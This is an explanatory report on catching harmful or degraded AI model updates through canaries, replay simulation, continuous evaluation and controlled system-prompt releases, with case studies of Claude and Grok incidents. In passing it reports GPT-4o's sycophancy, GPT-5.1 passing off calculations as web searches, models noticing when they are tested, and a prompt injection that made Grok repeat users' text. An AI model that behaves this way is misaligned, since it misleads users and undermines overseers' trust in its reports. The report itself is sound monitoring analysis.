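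Having people check the responses that the grader flags would avoid the need to grade millions. With the same imaginary grader, about 262,000 responses per group would be enough, and people would read only about 600 of them. This works if the reviewers can recognise the harm, but even clinicians often disagreed on mental health. On factual errors, people agreed with OpenAI's grader about 75% of the time, and when OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to identify more errors correctly than the people did.

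### Harm that takes weeks

A canary that lasts a few hours or days can't measure the effects of using a model for a month. In a joint study, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for a month. ChatGPT's humanlike voice mode made no difference, though the researchers had expected it to, and the people with the worst mental and social outcomes were on average those who used ChatGPT most. OpenAI stresses that these are correlations, and unhappy people may use a chatbot more. But if heavy use does contribute to the harm, a model that causes harm this way will also raise daily use, and higher daily use was one of the results that made HH look good.

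The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. We can't tell from these cases how much harm HH did, because it was the default for only a few days and the versions before and after it had similar faults. But the cases show that the effects can last for weeks or months.

Many of these harms also develop over the course of a conversation. Sharma and colleagues found that most conversations that could distort a user's beliefs escalated, with the user seeking validation, receiving it and building on it. A grader that reads one response at a time may find each one acceptable. Anthropic acknowledges that its own safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that emerge over time. Even its study of 1.5 million conversations didn't track users across conversations.

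Major model updates are infrequent enough to allow a longer canary. Google points out that a team releasing every day can't run a week-long canary unless it runs several at once, which it advises against because they interfere with each other. OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o came about ten weeks apart, so a month-long canary would have fitted between them. Engineers would have to apply any change to the system prompt or the harness to both groups during the canary, and keep each user in the same group throughout. Google warns that one response can change a user's next request, so a user who moved between groups would bring the effects of one model into conversations with the other.

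A canary release needs a very large number of users to detect a small rise in a rare harm. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Many of them would show those signs whichever model they used, so a worse model might add only a little to the total. Detecting a 10% rise, from 0.07% to 0.077%, would take about 2.4 million users on each model, all followed for as long as the harm takes to develop. ChatGPT has enough users for this, but most other products don't. The developer would also have to leave millions of people on a model it suspected might harm them.

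### What real conversations reveal

Developers still need live traffic. Google's engineers use canaries because test environments never match the real service exactly and tests never cover every situation, and both problems are worse for a model that people can ask anything. OpenAI's evaluations before launch missed HH's sycophancy, which users found in a weekend. OpenAI also released GPT-5.1 with a fault it calls calculator hacking, in which the model passed off calculations as web searches. It is hard to imagine anyone writing a test for that beforehand. Recent models also often detect signs that they are being tested, so their behaviour in ordinary conversations is better evidence than their behaviour in an obvious test.

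In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared Deployment Simulation, which replays recent conversations, with a more conventional test, OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content had changed by at least half from one GPT-5 model to the next. Deployment Simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts in 7, about what chance would give. A model can improve in ordinary use while getting worse on the hardest cases. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, for example, responses that helped with violent wrongdoing fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 in real use, but rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on Challenging Prompts.

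Their data also support comparing the canary with a control group that runs at the same time. Rates of bad behaviour often varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain part of this variation.

### Replaying old conversations

Software engineers have long used a similar technique, which Google calls traffic teeing. They copy live requests to a test system and discard its responses. Deployment Simulation adapts this to a chatbot, with a grader judging each new response in place of a user. A replay with a sycophancy grader would probably have exposed HH, whose flattery was common enough for users to notice immediately. Without that grader, OpenAI would have had to rely on the method's search for unfamiliar faults. The evidence that this search works comes mostly from one fault, calculator hacking, which the researchers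 looked for in retrospect.

The forecasts have a mixed record. Before looking at how GPT-5.4 behaved in use, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that their method would predict its rates of bad behaviour better than assuming the rates hadn't changed since the previous model. The results didn't support it. The simulation was closer for 11 of 20 behaviours but no better overall, largely because many rates had barely moved. Eleven behaviours had rates that changed by at least half, and the simulation was closer for 8 of them. Developers most want to know about these large changes, but they can't identify them before release, so an engineer who sees a big predicted increase has to decide whether to believe it.

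The largest error was for calculator hacking. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of the large errors seem to have come from differences between the replay software and the real service. When the researchers removed this source of error from their calculations, the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI considers this good news because it is easier to make a simulation more realistic than to predict what users will ask next.

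Realism is hardest to achieve for agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands and using other software. A replayed agent could delete real files or send real messages, so the researchers had another model simulate the results of its commands. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, and asked a third model to tell real endings from simulated ones. With a basic simulator, this model mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to what guessing would produce, when the simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of other commands and read-only network services.

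Outsiders can't normally run such tests because companies can't usually share private conversations, as OpenAI notes in a companion post. Williams and colleagues therefore also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data, and they correctly identified which of two models would behave better 64% of the time. An outside auditor could use WildChat to find a behaviour that had become ten times more common, but a doubling would be smaller than the average error.

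## Why can a degraded model run for weeks without setting off an alarm?

Engineers watch a canary closely for hours or days. After that they rely on monitoring, and the usual alarms go off when too many requests fail, responses slow down or the service stops responding. A degraded model may trigger none of these, because it still returns a fluent answer on time.

Outright failures get attention within minutes. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) reports that about 10% of requests to the company's Sonnet and Opus models began to fail at 17:23 UTC on June 16, 2026, and that a public notice was up by 17:29. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) records a similar problem on November 27, when engineers deployed a fix within six minutes of the first notice. By contrast, Anthropic took until September 4, 2025, to deploy a fix for a fault that had been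 making some of Claude's answers worse since August 5.

Silent faults are common. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classified 53% of verifiable public incidents as silent. The true share may be higher, since a fault that nobody notices never becomes a public incident.

### Three bugs in one month

Anthropic serves Claude directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, using three kinds of chip that each need their own optimised software. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes three bugs in this infrastructure that overlapped in August and September 2025.

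On August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens, or word fragments. Ordinary requests misrouted to these servers got worse answers. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change unintentionally sent many more short requests to the same servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. On Amazon's service, the share peaked at 0.18%.

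About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Even a small share of misrouted requests can affect a large share of users. If a router misdirects 0.8% of requests at random, someone who makes 45 requests has a 30% chance of having at least one misdirected. Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. Some people therefore got a long run of poor answers while others saw nothing wrong.

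The output corruption began on August 25, when Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its TPUs, Google's AI chips. A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token and drawing one at random according to those probabilities. The faulty configuration occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never appear. The answer to an English question might have a Thai greeting in the middle, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. This affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic rolled the change back.

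The compiler fault involved the way the software finds the most probable tokens. Claude draws only from these, typically the ones that together make up 99% or 99.9% of the probability. Sorting every token is slow because each model is spread across dozens of chips or more, so Anthropic used a faster method called approximate top-k, which was supposed to make errors only among the least probable ones.

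In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared when the model was set to always choose it. Claude calculates token probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which turns Anthropic's code into chip instructions, converted some steps to 32 bits for speed. As a result, different steps could rank different tokens highest. The engineers added a workaround. On August 26, 2025, they replaced it with what they believed was a proper fix, but the workaround had also been hiding a separate bug in approximate top-k, a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together), the shortcut returned completely wrong results.

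Anthropic confirmed this fault in Haiku 3.5, its small model, and rolled back the change there on September 4. It rolled back the change for Opus 3 on September 12, after recognising the symptoms in users' reports. It also did so for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it couldn't reproduce the bug there. It then switched to an exact search, which was only slightly slower.

None of the three bugs changed the model's weights. When users complained in April 2024 that Claude 3 had got worse, Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied that every server loaded the same unchanging file and ran the same software, and that he saw nowhere "drift could happen" (quoted in Willison, 2024). He may have been right about Claude 3, but his argument depends on both the file and the software staying the same, and the software changed in August 2025.

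### Why the checks passed

Anthropic normally ran checks that included benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics and spot checks by engineers, and deployed changes to small canary groups first. Neither the checks nor the canary deployments caught the degradation that users were reporting.

Degradation can go unnoticed partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a stray character breaks a program Claude is writing, Claude can run the program, read the error message and fix the mistake. A benchmark that checks only the finished program will count this as a success. A user would have waited longer for the same result, or copied the broken code from a chat where nothing had run it.

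Canaries were also poorly suited to these bugs. The top-k fault could come and go depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt might work once and fail the next time, and a small canary group may seldom produce the conditions that trigger the fault. The routing bug had been live for 24 days when the load-balancing change increased its reach as much as twentyfold. If Anthropic ran a canary for another change to Sonnet 4 in those 24 days, the control group probably had misrouted requests too, which would have hidden the fault.

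The remaining evidence came from users. By late August, developers were posting examples of poor answers on Reddit, X and YouTube, and some suspected that Anthropic was throttling Claude or had quietly swapped the model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Anthropic denies ever reducing quality because of demand or server load. It had struggled to distinguish the early complaints from ordinary variation in feedback. Later complaints seemed to contradict each other because each bug produced different symptoms at different rates on different hardware. When complaints jumped on August 29, engineers didn't immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change.

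Anthropic admits that it relied too much on noisy evaluations and had no clear way to link complaints to recent changes. It first disclosed two of the faults on September 9, in *Model output quality* (2025), and credited detailed user reports with helping to isolate them.

### Privacy and debugging

Anthropic's internal controls limit how and when its engineers can read conversations with Claude, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback. The controls protect people who ask Claude about their health or paste in their employer's code, but they also kept engineers from reading the conversations they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs. Willison highlighted this as a reason the investigation was especially difficult.

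Looser rules on reading users' conversations would probably have helped only to a limited extent. Even with the exact conversation, an engineer might have rerun the prompt without reproducing the top-k fault. Engineers could find the misrouting without reading the text, because the length of each request and the server that handled it are enough to identify short requests on long-context servers. They could also compare thumbs-down rates between groups of servers, or have a program count the English conversations in which Thai characters appear and report only the total.

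The conflict between privacy and debugging is more serious for faults that nobody has thought to measure, because someone has to read the bad answers to find out what is wrong. Anthropic depends on users choosing to send in these conversations through the thumbs-down button or a bug-report command in Claude Code, but users won't report a subtly wrong answer that they believe. The company has promised better tools for investigating such reports without weakening privacy.

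### What an objective for answer quality would need

To set an objective for answer quality, the developer needs questions with known answers or a grader it trusts. Even a healthy model will get many of the questions wrong, so a target of 99.9% correct would be useless on hard ones. It makes more sense to require that accuracy on a fixed set of questions stay within, say, half a percentage point of its level at launch.

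The developer then has to separate a real decline from noise. Even an unchanged model can give different answers on different hardware, or in a different batch, because of tiny rounding errors. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that compares two versions question by question and counts only the questions that exactly one version got right. The old version got *b* of these right, and the new one got *c*. If quality hasn't changed, each of these questions is like a coin toss, and *b* should be about half of *b* + *c*.

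Suppose two versions answer the same 10,000 questions. Only the old version is right on 540 of them (*b*), and only the new version is right on 460 (*c*). Accuracy has fallen by (540 − 460) / 10,000, or 0.8 percentage points. If the versions were equally accurate, chance would produce a split at least this unfavorable to the new one only about 0.6% of the time, so the decline is probably real. An engineer who compared only the overall scores, as if they came from separate sets of questions, would expect a drop that large by chance about 13% of the time (if accuracy is near 50%) and might dismiss it.

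In one experiment, Kübler and colleagues stored some of a small Llama model's internal numbers less precisely to save memory. Accuracy fell by 0.79 points. By their test, an equally good model would do this badly only about once in 59,000 times. They also recommend removing questions on which the versions are unlikely to disagree, since these cost money and add no information. This let them cut one large benchmark almost in half.

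Continuous tests also need a false alarm rate below the usual 5%, because at 5% an hourly test would go off more than once a day on a healthy model.

### Would continuous evaluation have caught the bugs?

After the incidents, Anthropic developed evaluations that distinguish more reliably between working and broken versions of its serving software. It also committed to running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, and added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

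Evaluating in production matters because a test on a correctly configured server can't detect a router that sends customers elsewhere. But the formula that Kübler and colleagues give for their test's power suggests that this alone would have been slow to find the misrouting. For an 80% chance of detecting a decline, with a 5% false alarm rate, the number of questions needed is approximately

*N* = 6.2 × *p* / *δ*²

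where *p* is the share of questions on which the two versions disagree and *δ* is the drop in accuracy. Anthropic's postmortem gives no figure for how much worse the misrouted answers were. Suppose misrouting made a right answer 20 percentage points less likely, and that 10% of answers would flip between right and wrong anyway. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.16 points, and detecting that would take about 245,000 questions. In the worst hour it would have fallen by 3.2 points, which about 800 questions could detect. If engineers tested each group of servers separately, fewer than 50 questions sent to the wrongly configured group would have been enough.

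So the breakdown by server can matter much more than the number of questions. Some faults can be caught without measuring answer quality. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the software engineer Mike Hearn, who criticised the apparent absence of unit tests, which check one piece of code against known results. Writing on the forum Hacker News, he complained that Anthropic's remedy was simply more evaluations. He has a point, because a test can give the top-k code a list of probabilities and check that it returns the largest one. The test would have to try many batch sizes and configurations, though, because this bug appeared only under some of them.

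Anthropic's monitoring may have improved. When users complained again in spring 2026, the company could "immediately confirm" that the API and the systems running the model were unaffected, according to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. But it spent a month investigating the complaints before announcing that changes to Claude Code and related products had caused the problems.

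### Monitoring from outside

Customers have begun to run their own checks. Marginlab, a company with no ties to the model developers, built a public tracker in response to the September postmortem. Every day it has Claude Code attempt 50 benchmark programming tasks, using the same software as an ordinary user. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports that a single day's pass rate must change by 13.8 percentage points to be statistically significant. The threshold is 4.8 points for a week's 350 attempts and 2.3 points for 1,400 attempts. Assuming a 20-point loss on misrouted requests, a full week at the worst hour's misrouting rate would have lowered the pass rate by less than the weekly threshold.

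A much cheaper approach is to look for any change in the model, good or bad. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that requests a single token and records the probabilities the model assigned to the candidate tokens. Hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year, against $332 for a method based on benchmark questions, and were at least about as accurate in tests on slightly altered models. For more than four months, the researchers monitored 189 endpoints (the addresses through which customers reach particular models). They found 11 likely changes at the provider Chutes, 9 at Fireworks and none at OpenAI, and concluded that undisclosed changes are pervasive. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses the harder case in which customers can see only the model's answers.

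These methods suit a provider that replaces a model for everyone. If a fault affected only 0.8% of requests, as the misrouting did, a single hourly probe would reach a bad server about once every five days, and the unusual result would look like noise. A detected change may be harmless, so someone still has to check whether the answers got worse.

*Evaluation Blindness* recommends monitoring answers for changes in length, similarity to earlier answers and measures of quality suited to the task. These checks would probably catch a sudden burst of Thai, but they may miss plausible wrong answers. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) followed models through long conversations and found that their accuracy fell within the first 20 turns, while their replies stayed coherent and became more alike. An alarm triggered by a drop in coherence or stability would not have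 gone off, and none of the signals in the study passed its tests for early warning.

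## Should a system prompt edit be treated like a code release?

One of the changes behind the Claude Code complaints of spring 2026 was a two-sentence addition to the system prompt. Anthropic added the sentences on April 16 to make Claude write less, after weeks of tests had found nothing wrong. It removed them four days later because they had made Claude worse at programming. Incidents like this are the main argument for putting prompt edits through the same controls as code. But a code change that spring passed all of Anthropic's code controls and still did damage for 15 days.

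### Easy to read, hard to predict

A prompt edit is the easiest way to change how a deployed model behaves, since it needs no training and takes effect at once. It is also in plain language, so anyone on the team can read a new sentence and feel sure what it will do, which nobody feels about new weights. Treynor Sloss's developers relabelled their launches as "flag flips" to avoid a review, but a prompt edit hardly needs relabelling because it already looks like a change of wording.

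A system prompt edit can still amount to a product launch. OpenAI built ChatGPT's study mode from custom system instructions. The mode guides students through a problem instead of giving them the answer. Willison's *55 posts tagged "system-prompts"* (2026) cites it as an example of how much AI companies get from prompts alone.

A program applies a setting the same way every time, but how a model follows an instruction depends on the rest of the prompt, the user's message and habits from training that vary between models. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) compares two prompts that Anthropic published for its chat apps. The older one included an instruction to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Anthropic dropped that line for Opus 4.7, presumably because the new model no longer overused them. By September the line was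 in the prompt for another model, Fable 5.1 (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*).

Businesses that write their own prompts have the same maintenance work. In July 2026, Anthropic advised customers to simplify their instructions for newer models. Futurum Group's *Anthropic's 80% Prompt Cut Shows AI Creating Its Own Technical Debt* (2026) points out that the files holding these instructions can also contain security rules and approval rights, so an engineer has to decide line by line what can be removed.

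### Three changes to Claude Code

On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. On high, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests had found medium slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change, but most people kept the default. On April 7, Anthropic restored the higher setting, and it now calls the change "the wrong tradeoff". Better tests might not have helped, because the existing ones had detected the loss of quality and Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind it.

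The March 26 change was an ordinary code change. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic also caches a processed copy of an active session, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new message, and discards the copy when the session goes idle. If a user returns after an hour, the model therefore has to process the whole conversation again. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team explained on Hacker News that, in an extreme case, this could mean processing 900,000 tokens and using a significant part of the user's allowance.

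To reduce this cost, Anthropic meant to delete the old reasoning once, when such a session resumed. Because of a bug, the program deleted it again on every later turn. Claude kept working without the record of why it had done things, and users saw it repeat itself and make odd choices. The deletions also caused cache misses, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

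The bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and the staff's own use of the program. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on April 10. When Anthropic later gave its automated reviewer the faulty code and the related repositories, the reviewer found the bug with Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6.

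In the two sentences of April 16, Anthropic told Claude to keep the text between tool calls (such as requests to run a command or open a file) to 25 words, and its final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic was preparing for Opus 4.7, which launched the same day and is wordier than its predecessor. Anthropic believes the wordiness also makes Opus 4.7 smarter on hard problems, so limiting length was likely to make it perform worse on them. The limit also applied to people using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which were less wordy.

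The three changes affected different users at different times, and for six days in April none of them was live. The complaints looked to Anthropic like broad, inconsistent degradation and were hard at first to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Some of the most detailed evidence came from outside Anthropic. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching the code first to editing it straight away. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the postmortem doesn't confirm all her claims, but that the symptoms match the causes Anthropic found.

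### Testing a prompt line by line

Anthropic found the harmful instruction by ablation, removing lines from the prompt and rerunning evaluations to see each line's effect. It used a broader set of evaluations than the one the edit had passed. On one of them, the word limits lowered the results of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. A team that runs enough evaluations will sometimes see a drop like that by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation when two models show it.

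The formula from Kübler and colleagues can be used to estimate how many questions such a test needs. Suppose the 3% means three percentage points, and removing a line changes the result on 10% of the questions. An 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% false alarm rate, requires 6.2 × 0.1 / 0.03², or about 690 questions. In a prompt of 50 harmless lines, though, a 5% false alarm rate would make two or three of them look harmful. Lowering the rate to 0.1% per line prevents most of these false alarms but raises the requirement to about 1,700 questions per line, or 86,000 answers for each model. Computers can still run these programming tasks in parallel, without any model training in between.

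Ablation can miss instructions that overlap. If two lines are both instructions to keep answers short, removing one may change nothing because the other still has its effect. Testing every pair would reveal this, but a 50-line prompt has 1,225 pairs. Overlap may matter in Claude Code, since Anthropic found that the word limits caused damage when combined with other prompt changes. According to InfoQ, a Reddit user found that the prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic had announced the reversal. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic removed the word limits but left milder requests for brevity in the prompt.

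Anthropic has promised to run broad evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, separately for each model, and to continue the ablations. It has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit, and it has told developers to restrict instructions meant for one model to that model. Any change that might reduce intelligence will also go through a soak period (limited use before wider release) and then a gradual rollout. More staff will use the public version of Claude Code instead of a version for testing new features. SRE teams already do much of this for configuration, but the attention to single lines and individual models is new.

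### Grok in May and July 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, somebody bypassed xAI's review process and changed the system prompt of the Grok bot that answers posts on X, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). For a few hours, Grok made false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI called the edit unauthorised, but heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* pointed out that the company didn't name the person responsible or explain how they had such extensive access without anyone noticing.

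xAI had given the same explanation in February, when Grok briefly censored unflattering mentions of Donald Trump and Elon Musk, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). In a post he later deleted, xAI's Igor Babuschkin described an employee who had pushed a prompt change they thought would help "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Willison quotes the post in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*.

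After the May incident, xAI promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without a review, and a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems missed. It also began publishing its prompts on GitHub so the public could comment on every change, as Engadget reported in *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

Less than two months later, two sets of instructions changed within days of each other, and the public could see only one of them. Over the weekend of July 5 and 6, xAI added two lines to the published prompt, telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported users' complaints on the morning of Tuesday, July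 8.

By then a different update, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday, had been live for almost nine hours. The update changed code upstream of the Grok bot and unexpectedly appended instructions that xAI had retired. On Tuesday Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and answered questions about a Jewish surname with a string of antisemitic stereotypes, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). xAI noticed the replies that morning and disabled the bot at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update.

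xAI also used ablation to find the cause. In a statement reproduced in full on the Dutch page *Groks instructies*, it blamed three of the revived lines. One told Grok that it wasn't afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the last told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. A reviewer who pictured a thread about football would see little wrong with the last two. In a thread full of hate, they amounted to an instruction to join in.

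Outsiders first suspected the weekend edit because it was the one they could see. Willison called its lines his best guess at the cause, then corrected himself when xAI published its explanation. The timing favours xAI's account, because the weekend lines had been live since Sunday and the trouble peaked on Tuesday. But both sets of lines were live together for part of that time, and xAI also removed the line about political incorrectness on Tuesday. xAI's statement gives no figures from its ablations, so the weekend edit may have contributed.

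The programmer Ian Bicking, quoted in Willison's collection, objected to blaming any prompt. He argued that a change of wording can't push other companies' models into Nazism, so xAI's looser approach to training must be part of the cause. He is probably right, and that makes it more important to test an edit on the model that will receive it, since a sentence that is harmless with a well-trained model may do a great deal of harm with another.

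xAI did have tests. Before it connects a new model to the bot, it evaluates the model alone and then the whole system, including the bot's prompt, against the kinds of people who post on X. The July update changed the code around the model and left the model alone, so a process built around new models could easily have missed it.

### Have xAI's remedies held?

The July failure shows that xAI's new review rule covered too little. Reviewers could have checked and approved every change to the prompt file without ever seeing the lines that caused the failure. Nobody had made an unauthorised edit, so the failure doesn't show that the rule had broken down.

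Publication of the prompts failed in a similar way. The text that xAI blamed had never appeared in its public repository, which staff updated by hand. Willison suggested updating the repository automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. In its apology, xAI said it had removed the old code and rebuilt the system, and that it would publish the bot's new prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI also tested the repaired system on simulations of the posts and threads that had triggered Grok's behaviour, and added monitoring and pre-release checks.

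For a while xAI published its changes promptly. But Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that by June 2026 the repository had not been updated since December. In July 2026 xAI released the code of its programming tool, Grok Build, including the system prompts. It released everything in a single commit with no history (Willison, 2026), so outsiders could read the current prompts but couldn't see what had changed.

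Grok's weakness to other people's text has also come back. In August 2026 users got it to repeat inflammatory text from their X profiles, including a false accusation against Musk and a call for his assassination, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). Prompt injection means planting text for a model to read and treat as an instruction. The 2025 failure involved posts and retired instructions, so the bug is different, but in both cases Grok amplified text X users had written.

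Later that week, some users of Grok Lite received strings of unrelated words instead of answers. The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) reported that xAI called this a rare temporary glitch and pointed to a status page that showed no incidents. Nothing connects the gibberish to a prompt edit, but the episode suggests that the promised round-the-clock monitoring was not updating the status page.

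### Who publishes system prompts?

AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public*, written after the May incident, argued that other companies should do the same, but few have. The Future of Life Institute reviewed nine developers and credited only Anthropic and xAI with publishing the prompts of deployed models. It found no such disclosure from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, although OpenAI does publish the instructions for its Codex programming tool.

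Outsiders can see from Anthropic's dated prompts, for example, that the company added a long section against reproducing song lyrics within days of the news that two music publishers were suing it. But the published prompts leave out descriptions of the model's tools and blocks of text that the app adds when certain features are on. Willison found that one of those blocks had contained rules for when Claude may end a conversation. Anthropic also doesn't publish the prompt for Claude Code, so the public record would not have shown the word limits. One commenter on Hacker News asked Anthropic to at least tell users when that prompt changes, since it had published benchmark results obtained with an older version.

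Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have to include the system prompt in their Model Report. The report goes to regulators, who could use it to check whether a prompt matches a company's stated principles, but customers still wouldn't know why their assistant had changed overnight.

Publishing system prompts lets more people look for bad edits, but usually only after the edits are live. The weekend edit to Grok was public and users objected to it, yet it stayed in place until Tuesday. To stop a bad edit before it reaches users, a company needs its own controls.

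### What a controlled prompt release needs

A version history is the easiest control to add, but it has to record the text the model actually receives. Software often assembles a prompt from several files, and the July 2025 Grok incident showed the risk of monitoring only one of them. A simple program could compare the assembled prompt with the approved version and raise an alarm if they differ. It would have caught the revived lines on Monday night, before Grok had answered anyone. The history should also record the model and harness versions, because an old prompt combined with a new model is untested.

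xAI already had a review process before the May edit, but someone with enough access ignored it. Review by a second person should be impossible to bypass, so the servers should reject any prompt without a recorded approval from someone other than its author.

Each edit also needs evaluations on every model that will receive it, because reviewers can catch a political instruction inserted at three in the morning but are much less likely to catch a word limit that makes a model worse at programming. These evaluations should measure more than the behaviour the edit is meant to change, since a test of length alone would have scored the word limits as an improvement. For a bot that answers strangers in public, the tests should include hostile threads as well as friendly ones.

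Gradual exposure needs only a feature flag that gives the new prompt to some users. Google's rule of thumb would have applied the July update to 0.1% of Grok's traffic on its first day. If harm is proportional to traffic, that would have cut the damage over those 16 hours by a factor of a thousand. The reduction might have been larger, because Grok's earlier replies in a thread became input for its later ones, much as in Google's bugs of order two. But Grok replies in public, and a single screenshot of a chatbot praising Hitler can reach far more people than the canary group.

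For Claude Code, a canary could have measured how often the program completed a task. By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting a fall in that rate from 60% to 57% takes about 4,200 tasks in each group. A popular programming tool would reach that number quickly, so the difficult part is judging whether each task succeeded.

A soak period catches problems that need time to appear, such as a bug in sessions left idle for an hour. It adds little if nobody measures the right thing. The word limits had several weeks of internal testing, and more weeks with the same evaluations would probably have led to the same decision.

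Finally, one person should have the authority to reverse the edit and should know beforehand what result would require a reversal. Anthropic kept the lower reasoning default for 34 days and spent part of that time redesigning the menu around it. An owner who had agreed on March 3 to restore the old setting if complaints rose by a certain amount would probably have acted sooner.

### When there is no time

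All this takes time, and speed is much of what makes a prompt useful. OpenAI's late-night edit to GPT-4o's prompt reduced the model's flattery before the 24-hour rollback began. Prompts can also compensate for a fault in training. GPT-5.5 had an odd habit of mentioning goblins, and it was already in training when OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that employees noticed the habit while testing the model in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt. Requiring a month of soaking for such an instruction would leave users with the fault for that long.

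Quick fixes to a system prompt can also go wrong. In July 2025, Grok 4 sometimes answered "MechaHitler" when users asked for its surname. It had no surname, so it searched the web and found the meme. xAI changed the prompt to stop Grok from searching for information about itself, then had to add the words "even when asked". The incomplete fix was harmless, but an equally hasty edit with a broader instruction could do more damage than the original fault.

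Hilton's advice to restore the old version first and look for the cause afterwards works well for prompts. The person on call should be able to undo a recent edit alone and immediately, provided the model hasn't changed since. Adding a new instruction is riskier, because it creates a combination of prompt and model that nobody has used. Even in an emergency, there is still time for a colleague to read the new instruction and for a small set of automated tests to run before it goes to everyone. The soak period should be skipped instead, because it takes days.

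An emergency edit can go live before the full evaluations are run, but it should expire on a set date unless somebody renews it. Otherwise temporary lines pile up, and later staff are afraid to remove them because nobody remembers what they were for. Teams should also delete retired instructions from the code, because the ones xAI left in its code came back in July.

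## What does rolling back a model restore, and what does it leave behind?

An engineer can undo a prompt edit by restoring the old text. Undoing a change to a model's weights means loading the previous weights onto many machines while people are using the service, which took OpenAI about 24 hours with GPT-4o in April 2025. The faulty version's conversations, saved notes and finished work remain after the rollback, and the restored model may keep using them.

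### Putting the old weights back

The developer first needs a copy of the old weights that its current software can still run. Storing one is cheap. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which a server reading 10 gigabytes a second can load in under two minutes.

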